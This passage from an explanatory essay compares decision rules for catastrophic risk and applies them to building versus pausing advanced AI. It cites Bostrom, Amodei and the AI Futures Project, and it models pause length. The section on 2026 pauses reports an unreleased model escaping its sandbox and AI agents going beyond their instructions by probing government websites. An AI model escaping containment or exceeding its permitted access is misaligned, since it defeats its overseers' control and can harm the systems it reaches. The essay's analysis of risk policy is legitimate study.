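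The practical defense is reasonable when one option is much more dangerous than another and offers only modest benefits. Stefánsson agrees that the lexical rule may often work better in practice than trying to calculate expected utility. The defense is less convincing when the risks are close, because the choice then depends entirely on which risk is lower, and poor estimates can't show which one is.

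### Safety-first investing

Economists faced the same problem in choosing investments. In 1952, fifty years before Bostrom proposed maxipok, A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should set a disaster level, d, and minimize the probability that their wealth falls to d or below. If d is the line between catastrophic and acceptable outcomes, Roy's rule is maxipok. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) groups Roy's rule with lexicographic utility and notes that both assume that survival has priority instead of deriving that priority.

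Roy's investor might know only the mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, of each portfolio's final value. If μ is above d, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of disaster:

Pr(W ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

where W is the investor's final wealth. The investor can then minimize the right-hand side, which means choosing the portfolio with the largest value of (μ − d)/σ.

This shortcut picks the wrong option from A and B, at least for someone who wants the lower probability of catastrophe. With d at 0, the figures are:

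| | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation | Upper limit on Pr(catastrophe) | Actual Pr(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 31.6 | 2.60 | 0.148 | 0.10 |
| B | 71.2 | 28.3 | 2.51 | 0.158 | 0.08 |

The shortcut selects A because its higher mean more than makes up for its larger spread. Both limits are correct, but the option with the lower limit does not have the lower probability of catastrophe.

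For investments whose returns follow a normal distribution, the ratio ranks the probabilities correctly. With existential risk, the outcomes aren't normally distributed, because they fall into separate groups. A normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation would give a probability of catastrophe of about 0.5%, but A's actual probability is 10%.

### A cap on the probability of catastrophe

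In 1955 another economist, Lester Telser, proposed that investors should maximize expected return among the portfolios whose probability of disaster is no higher than some cap. Applied to A and B, the rule works as follows:

| Cap | Options allowed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A and B | A, which has the higher expected value |
| 0.09 | B | B |
| 0.05 | Neither | None |

Unlike lexical priority, a cap lets the chooser compare all the options that are safe enough by quality. With a cap of 0.10 and M also available, the chooser would select M. But a strict cap doesn't determine a choice when every option exceeds it, the kind of situation that led the regulator to look beyond maximin. The regulator could then fall back on maxipok or raise the cap.

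A cap also lets a tiny difference in risk decide the choice. If the cap is 0.09, a risk of 0.090001 rules an option out, whatever its benefits. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, notes that a fixed cap therefore conflicts with both continuity and independence. To see the conflict with independence, suppose humanity gets a guaranteed mediocre future if a coin lands heads and the outcome of the chosen option if it lands tails. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.05 if the chooser plans to take A on tails and 0.04 with B. Both are below 0.09, so the chooser plans to take A, with an expected value of 71 rather than 65.6. But once the coin lands tails, A's risk is 0.10, which is above the cap, so the rule requires B.

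Caps are also hard to apply one decision at a time. Stefánsson proves that a rule that combines a fixed cap with some trade-offs between risk and benefit can permit each part of a plan but prohibit the whole, even if the parts don't interact. For example, it might permit each chemical in a set but not all of them together. If 20 projects each carry an independent 0.5% risk of catastrophe, each is within a 9% cap, but their combined risk is about 9.5%. A regulator would have to consider every project that anyone might ever propose, or divide the cap among them in advance.

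There is also no obvious place to put the cap. Arzac reports that supporters of caps admit that the right level may depend on how much expected wealth the investor gains by raising it. He suggests finding the best portfolio at every possible cap and then choosing among them, but shows that this set can include poor choices. In his example, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected values of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. With a cap of 0.60, the investor would choose the second. But a coin toss between the other two would have the same 0.55 chance of ruin and a higher expected value, 1.005.

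### A penalty for catastrophe

Harry Markowitz, one of the founders of portfolio theory, proved a result that Arzac uses to find a consistent alternative. If investors care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accept the axioms of expected utility theory, they must rank portfolios by expected wealth minus a constant multiple of the probability of ruin. Applied to existential risk, the score of an option is

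Score = EV − L × Pr(catastrophe)

where L is a penalty that the chooser sets. For the two options, this gives

Score(A) = 82 − 0.10L

Score(B) = 71.2 − 0.08L

B wins if 0.02L is greater than 10.8, so L must be greater than 540, or 5.4 times the value of the best future. A penalty of 540 has the same effect as giving catastrophe a value of −540 instead of 0.

People rarely have a direct opinion about whether L should be 500 or 600. It is easier to ask what risk of catastrophe they would accept to replace a certain mediocre future with an otherwise certain excellent one. The highest acceptable risk is

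p = 40 / (100 + L)

With no penalty, the highest acceptable risk, p, is 40%. With a penalty, L, of 540, p is 6.25%, so anyone who would refuse a 6% risk should choose B. A p of 1% corresponds to an L of 3,900. B beats M as well only if L exceeds about 20.8 million, which corresponds to a p of about two in a million. The lexical rule is the limit as L grows and p falls to zero.

Expected value would also favor the strong world government if a catastrophe carried a penalty of more than four times the value of the future. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that expected utility theory limits how much anyone should sacrifice to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and that this limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. If a catastrophe would reduce the value of the future to zero, removing a 1% risk is worth at most 1% of that value. A penalty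 of 540 raises this limit to 6.4%, but it still shrinks with the risk.

The penalty is hard to justify. Expected value already counts the loss of the whole future, because catastrophe is worth 0 and an excellent future 100. Subtracting another 540 counts some of that loss twice unless there is a further reason for it, such as the suffering a catastrophe would involve or a belief that causing extinction is wrong beyond the value it destroys. General caution is not enough, since a cautious person would also care about the gap between mediocre and excellent futures. The full penalty also applies to a future just below the line, so the line's position still matters, although the jump in value there is now finite.

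### Grand challenges

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges" instead of following maxipok, and give catastrophe no special status. An event is a grand challenge if the decisions people make about it would raise or lower the expected value of the future by 0.1% or more. Possible examples are the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when AGI arrives.

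This threshold applies equally to changes in P and K. If P is 0.90, a decision qualifies if it changes P by at least 0.09 percentage points while K stays fixed, or changes K by at least 0.1% while P stays fixed. Adding a million good years to a billion would change K by 0.1%. The world government qualifies because it would change expected value by about 4%. A ten-year delay in settling space does not qualify if settlement would last a billion years, and neither does a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe.

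The proposal helps people decide what to pay attention to, but they need another rule, presumably expected value, to make the choice itself. For example, the choice between A and B is clearly a grand challenge, but classifying it that way doesn't select A. The threshold also applies to the event rather than to what any one person can do about it, so donors would still have to compare how much their money could achieve. Finally, the threshold has a milder version of the problem with caps, because a hundred decisions that each change expected value by 0.05% could together change it by about 5%, though none would qualify alone.

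### What each rule requires

| Rule | What the chooser needs to know or decide | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | Which option has the lower probability of catastrophe | B |
| Maxipok, then expected value | The same, plus expected values if the probabilities tie | B |
| Roy's shortcut | A disaster level, and each option's mean and standard deviation | A |
| Cap | A cap, whether each option is below it, and which of those has the highest expected value | A at 0.10, B at 0.09, neither at 0.05 |
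| Penalty | A penalty, and the differences in expected value and in the probability of catastrophe | A if L is below 540, B if it is above |
| Grand challenges | Whether the decision changes expected value by at least 0.1% | None |

Maxipok requires the least information, so it may be the only one of these rules that a regulator can use if they can tell which option is safer but know almost nothing about K. A regulator with even rough estimates of K could use a penalty, often without needing an exact value for L. For example, if the safer option has a probability of catastrophe 0.02 lower and an expected value between 5 and 15 points lower, the rule favors it at any penalty above 750 and favors the other option at any penalty below 250.

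A cap is hard to apply because it depends on the total probability of catastrophe, not just the difference between the options. Suppose a separate danger, which neither A nor B affects, has a 5% chance of destroying humanity. The total probability is then 0.145 under A and 0.126 under B, so both now exceed a cap of 0.10. The same danger reduces the gap in expected value and the gap in the probability of catastrophe by 5% each. Someone using a penalty would therefore still switch from A to B at a penalty of 540, without needing to know the size of the other danger.

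## Applying the rule to building or pausing advanced AI

Neither building advanced AI now nor pausing first is safe. AI built now might wipe out humanity or take permanent control. During a pause, some other danger could destroy civilization, or the pause might never end. If it does end, the AI that follows could still cause a catastrophe. The two options therefore tie under maximin, and under maxipok the better one is whichever has the lower total probability of catastrophe.

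### The four probabilities

The comparison needs four numbers:

- r0 is the probability of existential catastrophe if developers build advanced AI now.
- r1 is the probability of existential catastrophe if they build it after a pause.
- b is the probability that something else causes an existential catastrophe during the pause.
- s is the chance that the pause becomes permanent.

Assume for now that a permanent pause is itself an existential catastrophe. Pausing then leads to an acceptable outcome only if humanity survives the other dangers, lifts the pause and builds AI safely, which has a probability of (1 − b)(1 − s)(1 − r1). Pausing is better under maxipok if

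b + (1 − b)[s + (1 − s)r1] < r0

For illustration, let r0 be 0.10, r1 be 0.06 and b be 0.01. These numbers are invented.

| s | Probability of catastrophe with a pause | Probability without one | Maxipok favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.088 | 0.10 | Pausing |
| 0.033 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.10 | Building now |

The pause lowers the risk from AI by four percentage points. Other dangers offset about one of those points, so the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about three percent. When all four numbers are small, pausing is better if the reduction in AI risk, r0 − r1, is greater than roughly b + s, the sum of the risk from other dangers and the chance that the pause becomes permanent.

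Whether pausing is safer depends on the level of risk from AI as well as on how much a pause reduces it. Suppose a pause would cut that risk by 40%. If r0 is 0.50, pausing is safer until s passes 28%. If r0 is 0.01, pausing is more dangerous even if s is zero, because it lowers the risk from AI by only 0.4 percentage points and adds one percentage point of other risk. Forecasters who agree on the 40% figure could therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

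### Whether a permanent pause is a catastrophe

In 2002 Bostrom counted "technological arrest", a failure to develop an advanced civilization, as an existential disaster. He thought outcomes of this kind were much less likely than sudden extinction, but said they would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. A long pause in AI development might cause such a slowdown.

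A ban on advanced AI might not stop humanity from reaching technological maturity by other means. Let c be the probability that a permanent pause leads to existential catastrophe, either through stagnation or because humanity eventually succumbs to a danger that AI could have averted. The probability of catastrophe with a pause is then

b + (1 − b)[sc + (1 − s)r1]

If c is 1, this is the original formula. If c is 0.5, the break-even value of s rises from 3.3% to 7%. If c is lower than r1, a greater chance of permanence makes the pause look better, because AI that nobody builds cannot cause a catastrophe. Someone who would be content with a happy world that never built superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) may therefore count s in favor of pausing, while someone who accepts Bostrom's definition will count it against, even if the two agree on every fact about the pause.

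*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how a temporary pause could become permanent. Governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. Leaders might also never be very old or very sick, so each new group could have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries about it more if one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

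Bostrom explains how the chance of a pause becoming permanent depends on who pauses, though he does not estimate it. If the leading developer slows down voluntarily, its pause can last only until a competitor catches up, so s is very low. Bostrom puts that lead at a few months. A government moratorium can last longer and is harder to lift, especially if it comes from a popular movement against AI rather than from a technical judgment. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because developers would have nowhere left to continue. The pauses that could provide the most time therefore also tend to have the highest s.

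### Other dangers during a pause

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also gives an argument for building superintelligence early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other dangers. His main example was nanotechnology. He feared that people would be able to build destructive self-replicating machines before anyone had a defense against them, and he thought superintelligence would shorten this dangerous period. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

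This argument is why b counts only against pausing. If advanced AI did not reduce the other dangers, those dangers would not affect the comparison, and the break-even value of s would be 4.3% instead of 3.3%. If waiting did not make AI safer, r1 would equal r0, and any positive b or s would make pausing worse. Bostrom's argument from the order of technologies is therefore decisive only if the risk from AI stays about the same however long humanity waits.

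A longer pause raises b. If other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, b reaches about 1% after ten years. Existing AI systems may also raise b, because they would stay in use during a pause on new ones. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions systems that help people make new bioweapons, control swarms of drones or destabilize politics. It suggests that more advanced AI could have countered some of these threats.

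### How much safer a delay could make AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the value of a delay depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce" the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment, meaning how reliably AI systems do what people intend.

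Bostrom likewise expects a pause to be most useful if it comes late. In his model, safety improves at a moderate rate until developers have AGI. It then improves very quickly for weeks or months, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress stays fast for perhaps another year, then slows once they have solved the easier problems. A pause that begins too early would miss the fastest progress and might leave people less willing to pause again.

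The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

A simple model illustrates what these disagreements mean for maxipok. Suppose safety research removes 20% of the remaining risk from AI each year. Lowering the risk from 10% to 6%, as in the example, would then take about two years and three months. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year and s is zero, a pause of about 14 years gives the highest probability of survival. By then the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.45%, and another year of waiting would add more risk than it removes. If the other dangers carry a risk of 0.5% a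 year, the best pause lasts about seven years and leaves a 2.2% risk from AI. Binder (2021) weighed the same two kinds of risk in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

These ideal pauses are much longer than a year or two, but they assume that the pause will end on time. Building now is still better than the 14-year pause if s is above about 8%. Only a very durable agreement could keep every developer waiting for 14 years, and such an agreement might well stay in force after it is no longer needed.

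A pause could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that development could continue in secret or move to less scrupulous groups and less cooperative countries. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive afterward. Suppose AI built after the pause carries a 20% risk if a less careful developer takes over and a 6% risk otherwise. With b at 0.01 and s at 0.02, a 9% chance that a less careful developer takes over is enough to cancel the benefit of pausing.

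Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He favors slowing down instead. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan is meant to lower r1 without permanently giving up the lead, but it depends on leaders recognizing in time that negotiations have failed.

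### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies tried short pauses in 2026. One of them, OpenAI, halted training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the first halt came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused again in September, after its AI agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

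Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

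The delay to AI progress as a whole may be much shorter because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delay would not be longer because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

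To see how much such delays might improve the chance of survival, suppose again that r0 is 10% and that safety research removes either 20% or 50% of the remaining risk each year. Both rates are invented.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk from AI at 20% a year | Risk from AI at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 9.98% | 9.95% |
| 14-day waits | 37 days | 9.8% | 9.3% |
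| 60-day waits | 126 days | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| Full two-year pause | 2 years | 6.4% | 2.5% |

On these assumptions, the six-week delay hardly changes the risk. Maxipok could still favor it, because the rule requires no minimum benefit and a brief delay by one company is very unlikely to become permanent. At the slower rate of safety progress, the delay is worthwhile if s is below about one in 6,000. The longer waits reduce the risk more but are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

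Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. The analogy is apt if developers drive on regardless of what they learn, but less so if they use the time to find out where the edge is.

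A company that refuses to resume until it has fixed a security flaw may also lower r1 by more than the number of days gained would indicate. Lifland thinks that even the 14-day wait is useful as practice for longer ones. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. According to the statement, the world does not yet have such tools, and one signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." The table leaves out the possibility that short pauses that test these tools could make a later, longer pause safer.

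### People who would die during a delay

Under maxipok, deaths matter only if they are part of an existential catastrophe or make one more likely. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, so about 124 million would die during a two-year pause. Advanced AI might have saved many of them by curing diseases and slowing or reversing aging.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that safety should always come before speed for a utilitarian who counts all possible future people, but not always for someone with a "person-affecting" view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. On such a view, extinction is bad because it shortens existing lives, not because it prevents future ones. Someone who holds it has to weigh the risk that people will die in a catastrophe against the risk that they will die of old age before new technology can save them.

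A year earlier, Bostrom had considered building this concern into the definition of catastrophe. If a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, then a delay long enough for almost all of them to die would be an existential catastrophe. He left that question open. Under this definition, maxipok would rule out almost any pause that long, however safe it made AI.

His 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and calculates how much risk existing people should accept. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it immediately gives people more years on average than never building it if

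(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

When delay can make AI safer, Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best wait as

t = (1/k) × ln[r0(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400). If r0 is 10% and the risk falls by 20% a year, k is about 0.223 and the best wait is about five weeks. With the same r0 and the same rate of safety progress, the best pause under maxipok was about 14 years. If r0 is 20%, the best wait for existing people rises to about three years.

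Averaging life expectancy in this way has a consequence that few people would accept. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The 97% limit would then allow a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the rest gained 1,400 years each. He also finds that people who value each additional year of life less than the last should wait somewhat longer. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

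Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom summarizes the paper as favoring quick progress toward AGI, followed by readiness to pause briefly before using it at full scale. He denies that the analysis supports any particular policy by itself. In a note introducing the forum version, he says he had planned a companion analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk, which a follower of maxipok would need, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

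### Economic growth

Bostrom summarizes a 2024 model by Charles Jones of how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and it rises a great deal if AI also helps people live longer.

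A simplified calculation shows why the value of extra consumption matters so much. Let a person's consumption today be 1 and let the value of being alive at that level be 6, with death worth 0. Suppose AI would multiply consumption by 10 or by 1,000, and compare two ways of valuing the increase:

| Value of consuming c | Highest acceptable risk for 10 times as much | Highest acceptable risk for 1,000 times as much |
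|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln(c) | 28% | 54% |
| 7 − 1/c | 13% | 14% |

With the second formula, no amount of wealth is worth a risk above about 14%, because the value of consumption never exceeds 7. Like Bostrom's person-affecting model, this calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Under maxipok, economic growth matters only if it affects humanity's survival, and it may well. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity may now be advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raised short-term risk. If that is right, a pause that slowed the whole economy would prolong the dangerous period, and b should include that effect.

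### Who holds power afterwards

A pause could also change who controls advanced AI. In 2002 Bostrom warned that a small group in charge of the first superintelligence could impose its own values on the world, which might be an existential catastrophe, depending on the values. In a 2026 paper, he added that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, reduce democratic oversight and make a coup easier. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project's plan for a delay until 2040 would instead spread power across more companies and countries.

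If a regime is permanent and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, its probability is already part of r0 and r1. Maxipok ignores smaller differences, such as whether the benefits of AI go to one country or many, but these could easily decide the choice under expected value. In the example where s is 0.02, pausing raises the survival probability from 0.90 to about 0.912. If the pause also lowered the conditional value of the future by more than about 1.3%, perhaps by letting a less democratic government take the lead, building now would have the higher expected value.

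Pausing could also raise the value of the future conditional on survival. Amodei argues that slower progress would give the public more time to decide how society should use AI. If s is 0.05, maxipok favors building now, because pausing lowers the survival probability to about 0.884. But pausing would have the higher expected value if the extra time for public debate raised the conditional value of the future by more than about 1.8%.
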